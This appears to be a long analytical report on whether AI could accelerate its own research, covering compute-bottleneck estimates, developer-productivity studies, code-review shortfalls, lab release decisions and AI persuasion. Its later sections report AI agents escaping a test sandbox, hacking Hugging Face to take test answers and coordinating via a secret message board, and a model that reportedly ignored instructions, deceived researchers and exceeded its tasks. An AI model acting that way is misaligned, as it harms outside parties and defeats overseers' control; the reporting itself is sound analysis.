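| | Raw-compute model | Frontier-experiment model |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers need besides labour | Any compute | Experiments near the size of the best models |
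| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, allowing for errors in the data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Implication | Labour easily replaces compute | Labour can't replace experiments |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers without more experiments would add nothing to progress. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, each about two standard errors or more away, so random error probably doesn't explain the contradiction.

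The answer differs between the two models because the price of the input falls in one and rises in the other. In the raw-compute model, the input is a FLOP, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies responded by spending a larger share of their money on compute, as buyers do when an input gets cheaper and can easily replace another.

In the frontier-experiment model, the input is an experiment whose size grows with that of the best AI models. If the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, an experiment at 1 per cent of the size of the largest run costs 100 times as much as before. Companies spent a larger share of their money on compute even though, in this model, experiments had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't easily do without them.

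Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either model. The raw-compute model has better data, but the estimate changes completely when they take the size of training runs into account. That shouldn't happen if the model is correct.

The one-third assumption is a serious weakness, especially for the frontier-experiment model. It fixes the ratio of research compute to training compute, so in the data every company could always run the same number of frontier-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu accept that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, rather than the assumed third. Part of the difference may come from what each source counts as training. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't change the estimate of σ, but a shift by companies towards experiments over time would.

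Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends heavily on the choice of model. If σ is above one, AI labour can drive acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, as long as the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below one, acceleration requires each algorithmic improvement to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could start the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

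### Smaller experiments, better ones and the historical record

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that economists' estimates from other industries make compute look like too strong a bottleneck. It converts each elasticity into a top speed, which is how fast software would improve with unlimited AI labour and today's compute. With equal weight on labour and compute, the top speeds are:

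| Elasticity of substitution | Top speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

A small change in the elasticity makes a large difference to the top speed. Epoch AI earlier cited an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing, which corresponds to a top speed of about six times. Forethought considers a top speed below ten times implausible and puts the elasticity for AI research between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a lower top speed. For comparison, coding labour alone can't raise research effort more than about 15-fold in the AI Futures Model.

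One reason to expect a higher elasticity in AI research is that researchers can save compute in ways that have no equivalent in a factory. They can test an idea on a smaller model, stop a test as soon as it looks hopeless, or think longer about which test to run. A washing-machine factory can't learn how a full-sized machine will work by building a tiny one.

The estimates from manufacturing compare larger and smaller numbers of workers, but AI could also supply better workers. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. The manufacturing data also cover only about a twofold range in the ratio of labour to capital, far short of a thousandfold increase in labour.

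Companies could also reorganise their research to make better use of abundant labour. Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, possibly because people need time to invent new ways of working. Forethought suggests fast-thinking AI could make such changes in days or weeks. This is speculative, since a new research method may need testing.

Forethought's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a company needs half as much compute to train a model of a given capability, it can run twice as many experiments at that level with the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the same point about past improvements, which sped up both experiments and training runs.

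Sceptics can answer that the best models also keep growing, so researchers need ever larger experiments. They can cite Josephson's finding that the most valuable algorithms take the most compute to discover and validate. Forethought replies that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

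This is good evidence that the number of near-frontier experiments alone doesn't determine the pace of progress. But both staff and total experimental compute grew quickly throughout the decade, so the record can't show what would happen if only labour grew.

Ho and Whitfill show how much even a mild shortage of compute could matter. They assume an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute, so compute sets no hard ceiling on research, and they give compute two thirds of the weight. Doubling labour alone then raises research effort by only 26 per cent, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. The same weighting cuts the returns that drive the software loop to a third of their original value. Their central estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, both below the threshold of one.

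If Forethought is right that experiments will need less compute, most of this cut would disappear. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles both AI labour and the number of useful experiments, total research effort doubles too. The dispute depends largely on whether researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed level of capability while the best models improve. Forethought is not certain that they can, and tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

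### Experiments that could decide the question

Ho and Whitfill think that more analysis of the existing data will add little. Their own estimates illustrate the problem, because they measured research effort partly by counting papers on language models, while much of the progress came from research outside that field. For example, computer-vision research inspired the residual connections that language models use to pass signals between layers.

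They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms each group finds. If groups with a tenth of the compute find almost as many, labour is a good substitute for compute. A second study would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A third would vary algorithms and data separately to measure how much progress comes from better data, since extra research labour might be less useful if developers mainly need better data.

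Testing an algorithm at the scale of the best models requires enough compute to train one, so only a few companies could run all the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests cheaper versions. Companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling one input is probably too small a change for managers' guesses to show the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, doubling multiplies research output by 1.33 if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 1.46 if it is 2, and few managers could guess their team's output precisely enough to distinguish the two. A tenfold increase would multiply output by 1.82 or 4.33, which are much easier to tell apart.

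### More AI workers or a wider range of work

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, AI labour might grow too slowly to keep progress accelerating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this possibility with a fixed number of people and chips. It divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work each chip does on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as efficiency.

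If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but the research still has to wait for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow, so a company that was running 1,000 AI programmers has to divide the same chips between programmers, analysts and experiment designers.

Acceleration therefore requires sufficient returns on both. Each doubling of research effort must at least double efficiency. It must also move enough tasks from people to AI to at least double the maximum output that the remaining human tasks allow. Tadepalli estimated both returns, then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with randomly drawn inputs:

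| | Best estimate | 95 per cent interval | Share of runs above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

The efficiency figure, 1.07, is the ratio of the logarithms of two annual growth rates. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The efficiency growth rate is a weighted average of four estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, almost twice as much as learning all the other inputs together.

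To estimate capability returns, he combines growth in METR's time horizon with the length of the tasks METR uses. If a longer horizon lets AI do every task up to that length, each doubling of the horizon lets it do about 60 per cent of the remaining work. That figure is based on only 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. If the fit includes all tasks over an hour, the figure falls to about 30 per cent. Capability returns would then be roughly 1.4, which is still enough.

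Tadepalli points out that the 49 per cent is not a probability of acceleration. His model counts only the compute that runs AI workers and leaves out compute for experiments. He calculates that treating experimental compute as a research input would raise the logarithmic growth of research effort from 0.86 to about 1.15. With the same growth in efficiency, the returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.8, and the condition would no longer be met. But the model also leaves out full automation of research and AI that chooses experiments better than any person, either of which could make acceleration more likely.

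### Multiplying the links in the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes a simpler approach that doesn't need an exact formula for combining labour and compute. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and the loop's strength is the product of these elasticities, so a single weak link can make the whole loop weak. Where several loops run side by side, their strengths add up, as in the innovation-network model discussed earlier.

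For the software loop, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × ECI points gained from better algorithms × research gain per ECI point > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The paper uses a threefold annual increase for both, which gives a return of 1. It uses the slope of 6.5 from its regression of ECI on training compute for the effect of algorithms on capability, assuming that better algorithms raise capability just as more compute does. The research gain per point must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one ECI point better must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

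To estimate how far the loop is from this threshold, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to ln(4)/16, or 0.087, per point. The strength of the loop is therefore 1 × 6.5 × 0.087, or about 0.56.

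At that strength, an algorithm that raises efficiency by 10 per cent adds about 0.6 ECI points, which raises research effort by about 5.5 per cent. The extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 5.5 per cent, the next round adds about 3 per cent, and each later round adds less. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost 12-fold productivity gain over the same 16 points.

As long as staff and compute keep growing, the same equations imply that even a loop of 0.56, which is below the threshold, would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times (1/(1 − 0.56)) as fast as they would without it.

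All three numbers are weak, and plausible changes to any of them move the result a long way:

| Change to the calculation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Twofold productivity gain | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain in labour only, with labour a third of research | 0.19 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| The whole fourfold gain comes from the last 8 points | 1.13 |

The fourfold productivity gain is the weakest input. The paper describes it as very likely an overestimate and cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also appeared in a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the gain and the 16 points don't describe the same system. Even if engineers worked four times as fast, research as a whole would speed up by less, because experiments would take as long as before.

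The return to research depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate would raise the return from 1 to about 2.1 and put the loop above the threshold. But research effort may have grown more than threefold, especially since companies began running large numbers of coding agents, and that would lower the return. The estimate also assumes that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is roughly constant, which would be wrong if that growth had already begun to accelerate.

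As noted earlier, the slope of 6.5 may overstate the effect of compute. And many algorithms help large training runs most, so a gain in algorithms may not have the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

The average over 16 points may understate the loop's current strength, because early models were almost useless to researchers and each point probably adds more now than in early 2025. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

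An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage infinitely efficient would halve the total compute, and the other stage would use all that remained. The paper predicts that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making existing software run faster. Some of those gains are limited, since software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

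Some experimental evidence points to such limits. In a July 2026 study, METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. This suggests that extra AI labour quickly exhausts the easy improvements, though the agents' results come from a single run on one task.

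### What laboratories report about AI-led research

AI companies publish more direct measures of how much research their models do, but they choose and calculate these measures themselves. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of whether the research got better, since an AI can write a long program where a short one would do.

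Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. This ability is closer to the skill that could save compute, because choosing better experiments means fewer wasted runs. But a model that picks well from the options at one step may still plan a whole project badly.

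Tadepalli describes another Anthropic measure, which covers a wider range of work. The company sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each was automated. It has published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which kinds of work still depend on people.

In tests of individual research skills, AI does well on some and poorly on others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise software, but often fail at complex debugging. In one study, reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's.

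*Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts to complete whole research projects autonomously. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both research taste and execution.

Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. But a lasting weakness in research taste would matter a great deal when chips are scarce, because researchers need good judgement to learn more from a fixed number of experiments. Without it, more engineering labour would mostly produce more experiments waiting for chips.

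## What trials, firm data and release decisions show about the use of AI

A company that uses AI to write ordinary software doesn't have to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips, but its staff still have to check the code, release it and find users for it. Software is a good place to study these last steps because developers adopted AI early and their tools record almost every change they make.

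### A trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Otherwise, developers might have used AI mainly on easy tasks, which would have made the tools look faster than they were.

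The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20 per cent. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, this means they thought they had spent 80 minutes when they had spent about 119.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the developers used tools from the first half of 2025. Their mistaken beliefs still matter because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

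### Why METR couldn't simply repeat it

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results an unreliable guide to the true effect.

The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it.

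Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10 per cent for six of them and by 60 per cent for the other four. The average saving is 30 per cent. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of only 10 per cent. METR therefore thinks its second estimate is probably too low. The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

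*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum analysis, estimates speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent depending on the task and developer, compared with 6 per cent overall. Its author chose values to favour high speed-ups, so the upper end shows how much selection could matter and isn't a best guess.

Other study designs have their own problems. METR could assign each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI, which would stop them from choosing which tasks to leave out. But the keenest AI users would be even less likely to take part. METR could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, though these might not resemble the work people do.

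### Saving time on work of little value

Researchers who study records of ordinary work don't have to persuade people to give up AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI, depending on the person.

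METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the gain in productivity. When METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates, the judge usually gave longer times. The sessions also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who spends four hours coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings does 20 hours of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.

People also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a slightly nicer chart. In a small sample of one staff member's work, such jobs made up about 47 per cent of the time all the work would have taken without AI. If those jobs were worth nothing, a fourfold time saving would produce only about 2.1 times as much value.

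METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median worker reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any group.

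### From lines of code to releases

Faster developers don't necessarily deliver more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combines their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools, including autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task alone.

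The researchers counted output at several stages. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to the shared code, and a release is a packaged version for users. After developers adopted all three kinds of tool, their output grew as follows:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
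| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues compare each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. They avoid comparisons with other developers in the same year because some of those may have used AI privately. However, other changes during the year could then look like effects of AI. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI, and the check supported their results.

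They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-assisted output and the human effort at the next stage. At a stage where the two mattered equally, unlimited code would raise output by only 26 per cent. This is the weak-link argument applied within one production process. But the calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed, and developers who save time writing code could spend some of it reviewing code.

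Part of the decline from code to releases may also arise because the researchers count releases and not the features in them. If a team that publishes one version a month put twice as many features into each, the number of releases wouldn't change.

Finished code can also wait a long time for a release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a bug in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, was fixed in the source code in February. Nobody knew then that the bug was a security flaw, and Brotli's developers didn't publish a new version. Updated versions came out only after OpenAI found that attackers could exploit the flaw.

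Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose overall, especially on the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise on any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to attract a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, where AI could save money.

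### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at one business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

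Active developers' average monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compare each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtract the change over the same months among co-workers whose use of AI didn't change. If the new target made everyone submit 10 per cent more pull requests, for example, the subtraction would remove that increase.

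By this method, AI made developers about 1.46 times as productive, measured by pull requests, at the level of use in April 2026. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Other methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 to 42 per cent, and the lower estimates are statistically weak.

Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and doubled only after about nine months, so newer users might show little benefit in a short trial. The gain was 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but only 12 per cent in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. The weaker result in older projects fits METR's first trial, which used mature projects.

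The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't split their work into smaller pieces to reach the company's target for pull requests. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues couldn't measure whether customers got a better product.

The extra output also required much more inference compute. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Claude Code spending per pull request therefore grew about twelvefold.

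### When people stop reading the code

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were submitting them, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to check. The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing:

| Type of review | Share of pull requests at the start | Share at the end |
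|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. He et al. see human attention as the new bottleneck. The company still reached its target in the tenth month, while skipping human review for many changes. How much harm that did depends on how many mistakes the missing reviews would have caught.

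So far there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes after adopting AI, and they weren't especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. These checks would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair two years later. A maker of flight-control software would also have much less freedom to skip human review.

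Human review of code written with AI varies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very prolific users account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found in the open-source projects it studied that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by people with AI received no outside review or comment.

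### Wide use and small gains

Surveys of the wider workforce show how common AI use is, but give less information about what it produces. *AI at Work, Quantified* reports a Gallup poll in which half of US workers had used AI at work at least a few times in the past year. Someone who asked a chatbot three questions counts the same in that figure as someone who uses an agent all day.

Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that workers kept 66 per cent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and redid most of the output in only 5 per cent of cases. But outputs that needed less editing didn't consistently save more time, perhaps because a worker who changes nothing may still have to read everything.

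Heavy use of AI can also raise output only slightly. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised online code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. Most of the AI-written code therefore seems to replace code that people would have written themselves. They don't estimate the effect separately for people who adopted the newest agents, so their result may be compatible with the much larger effects that Demirer and colleagues find.

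### Why output might lag behind capability

One explanation is that organisations take time to change how they work. In the company that He and colleagues studied, developers needed months of practice and managers had to rebuild the review process. Similarly, large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s paid off only when firms also reorganised and trained their staff. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) finds that many employees are adapting to AI faster than their employers. Microsoft sells AI to those employers, so it has an interest in blaming slow results on their habits rather than on its product.

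AI may also still fail at tasks that people have to finish before the rest of the work is useful. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based job tasks, using over 17,000 ratings from people in those jobs. Performance was already high across a wide range of tasks, and it improved steadily instead of jumping on a few. If that continues, this explanation should get weaker for office work. It could remain strong for jobs such as repairing a boiler, which the tests didn't cover.

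Output statistics might also miss some of the benefits. A developer who uses the time saved to write clearer documentation produces something useful without adding a release. But the statistics can also miss harms, such as undiscovered security flaws, so better measurement wouldn't necessarily show a larger gain.

The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue is evidence that customers find the products useful. It is weaker evidence of how useful they are, because revenue measures what customers spend rather than what they gain. Suppose a developer costs an employer $15,000 a month. Spending $856 a month on an AI tool is worthwhile if it makes the developer's work about 6 per cent more valuable. The AI company's sales to that employer could then grow twentyfold, as spending did in He and colleagues' case, while the value of the employer's output rose by only a few per cent.

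For software, the explanations with the best direct evidence are slow reorganisation and the shortage of human attention. Both can ease with time, though automated review may ease the shortage by lowering standards. For the economy as a whole, the evidence is too limited to say how much each explanation contributes.

### Models that developers hold back

Developers sometimes delay AI on purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October.

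OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training with internet access blocked. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October.

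An 11-day pause has little effect by itself. If time horizons double every four months, the pause leaves them about 6 per cent shorter on a given date than they would otherwise have been. The new restrictions could matter more if they permanently slow research, for example because agents can no longer look things up online.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. The safety problem was therefore also a product problem, because a model that exceeds its authority is least suited to working unsupervised.

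Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved model, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models almost seven weeks before the release.

### Whether limits delay capability or its use

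The effect of a limit depends on where in the chain it applies. A training pause delays capability and everything that depends on it. OpenAI's pause also covered internal use of its best models, so it could have slowed the company's research. During a pause, a company can still use its chips to serve customers or test its security.

Cancelling a release mainly delays use by customers. The developer can still apply what it learned from training the model to the next one. It may also use the model in its own research, if it trusts the model enough. That condition matters for GPT-6.1 Astra because an agent that goes beyond its instructions can damage the developer's own systems.

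A company can also release a model but reserve some functions for approved users. It might do this for cybersecurity because the skill that agents used to find flaws in OpenAI's software helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Such a restriction delays some uses but not the model's development. The choice of approved users matters because defenders without access may fall behind attackers who have a different model.

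Requiring legal approval for products usually delays the use of AI without slowing its development. A hospital might have to wait for permission to use an AI system that the developer finished a year earlier, while the developer works on the next version. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that regulation could also keep people employed in research that AI can do alone. Such rules would slow the development of capability too.

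Long delays of this kind, like slow adoption, could reduce the income that pays for chips, but a delay of a few weeks would matter little to a company with other models on sale. Customers can also switch to a competitor in the meantime, so a limit at one company may change which company's AI people use more than it changes how much AI they use.

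## How AI acts on the world through networks, persuasion and machines

AI can also affect the world without customers choosing to use it. A software agent with an internet connection can act on other people's computers, a chatbot can change what someone believes, and a robot can move things. Agents are limited by their access to systems, chatbots by people's attention, and robots by parts, factories and whether they have enough skill to be useful.

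### Agents inside another company's systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in a closed environment whose only permitted outside connection was a service for installing software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into its production database to take the answers.

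The agents needed access, which they got through unknown software flaws, stolen credentials and login details that other people had left exposed online. They needed no robots, and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to use them. They also used a lot of inference compute to find a way out. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would have had more trouble getting the same behaviour.

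An intruder can lose access quickly. Hugging Face's security staff and their own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, and a software maker can fix a flaw once it knows about it. But an intruder needs only one way in, as Charles Jones's point about weak links and hacking implies.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can affect outside systems, but weaker evidence that they could gain lasting control. OpenAI describes the agents' goal as narrow. To control a bank's systems for months, agents would have to stay hidden from staff who can change passwords and disconnect machines.

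Much of the public account also comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of how the agents collaborated through a secret message board, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's wider review found a few other accounts that its models had entered, but nothing as serious. Two months before the September pause in training, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure, which slowed its research somewhat.

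### AI against expert persuaders

An AI system can gain access without breaking in if someone who already has access does what it suggests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, on how well AI persuades people.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000, let the debaters choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research.

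The table shows how much each group moved opinion compared with the control group. The canvassers, who ask the public for donations or support, took part in a later, similar experiment.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
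| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Most of the debaters returned for eight more hours of practice, during which they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

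The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The experiments didn't test speech, but saying 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so AI might lose much of this advantage when speaking.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was much more persuasive, but people may give away part of an unexpected pound more readily than their own wages.

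### From a changed mind to lasting power

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

The number of people a campaign reaches matters as much as how well it persuades them. Suppose a campaign has a million voters on its list, and 5 per cent agree to a 14-minute conversation. An effect of 12.9 points on each of them raises average agreement across the list by about 0.6 points, and an effect of 1.9 points raises it by about 0.1. The campaign could run all 50,000 conversations at once, but it can't make the other 950,000 people reply. The participants in the experiments were paid volunteers,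 so they may also have been unusually willing to listen.

Hundreds of millions of people already use popular chatbots every week, so the companies that run them have less trouble finding an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns all have the best AI, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help a small charity compete with a rich one. Which effect is larger depends on who controls access, and the experiments can't determine that.

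Someone could gain more by persuading one official than by persuading thousands of voters. But colleagues, rivals and rules usually limit what one conversation with an official can achieve. The experiments tested conversations between strangers about policy, so they don't show how often an AI could get a person in authority to act against their own interests or duties.

### Novices in a laboratory

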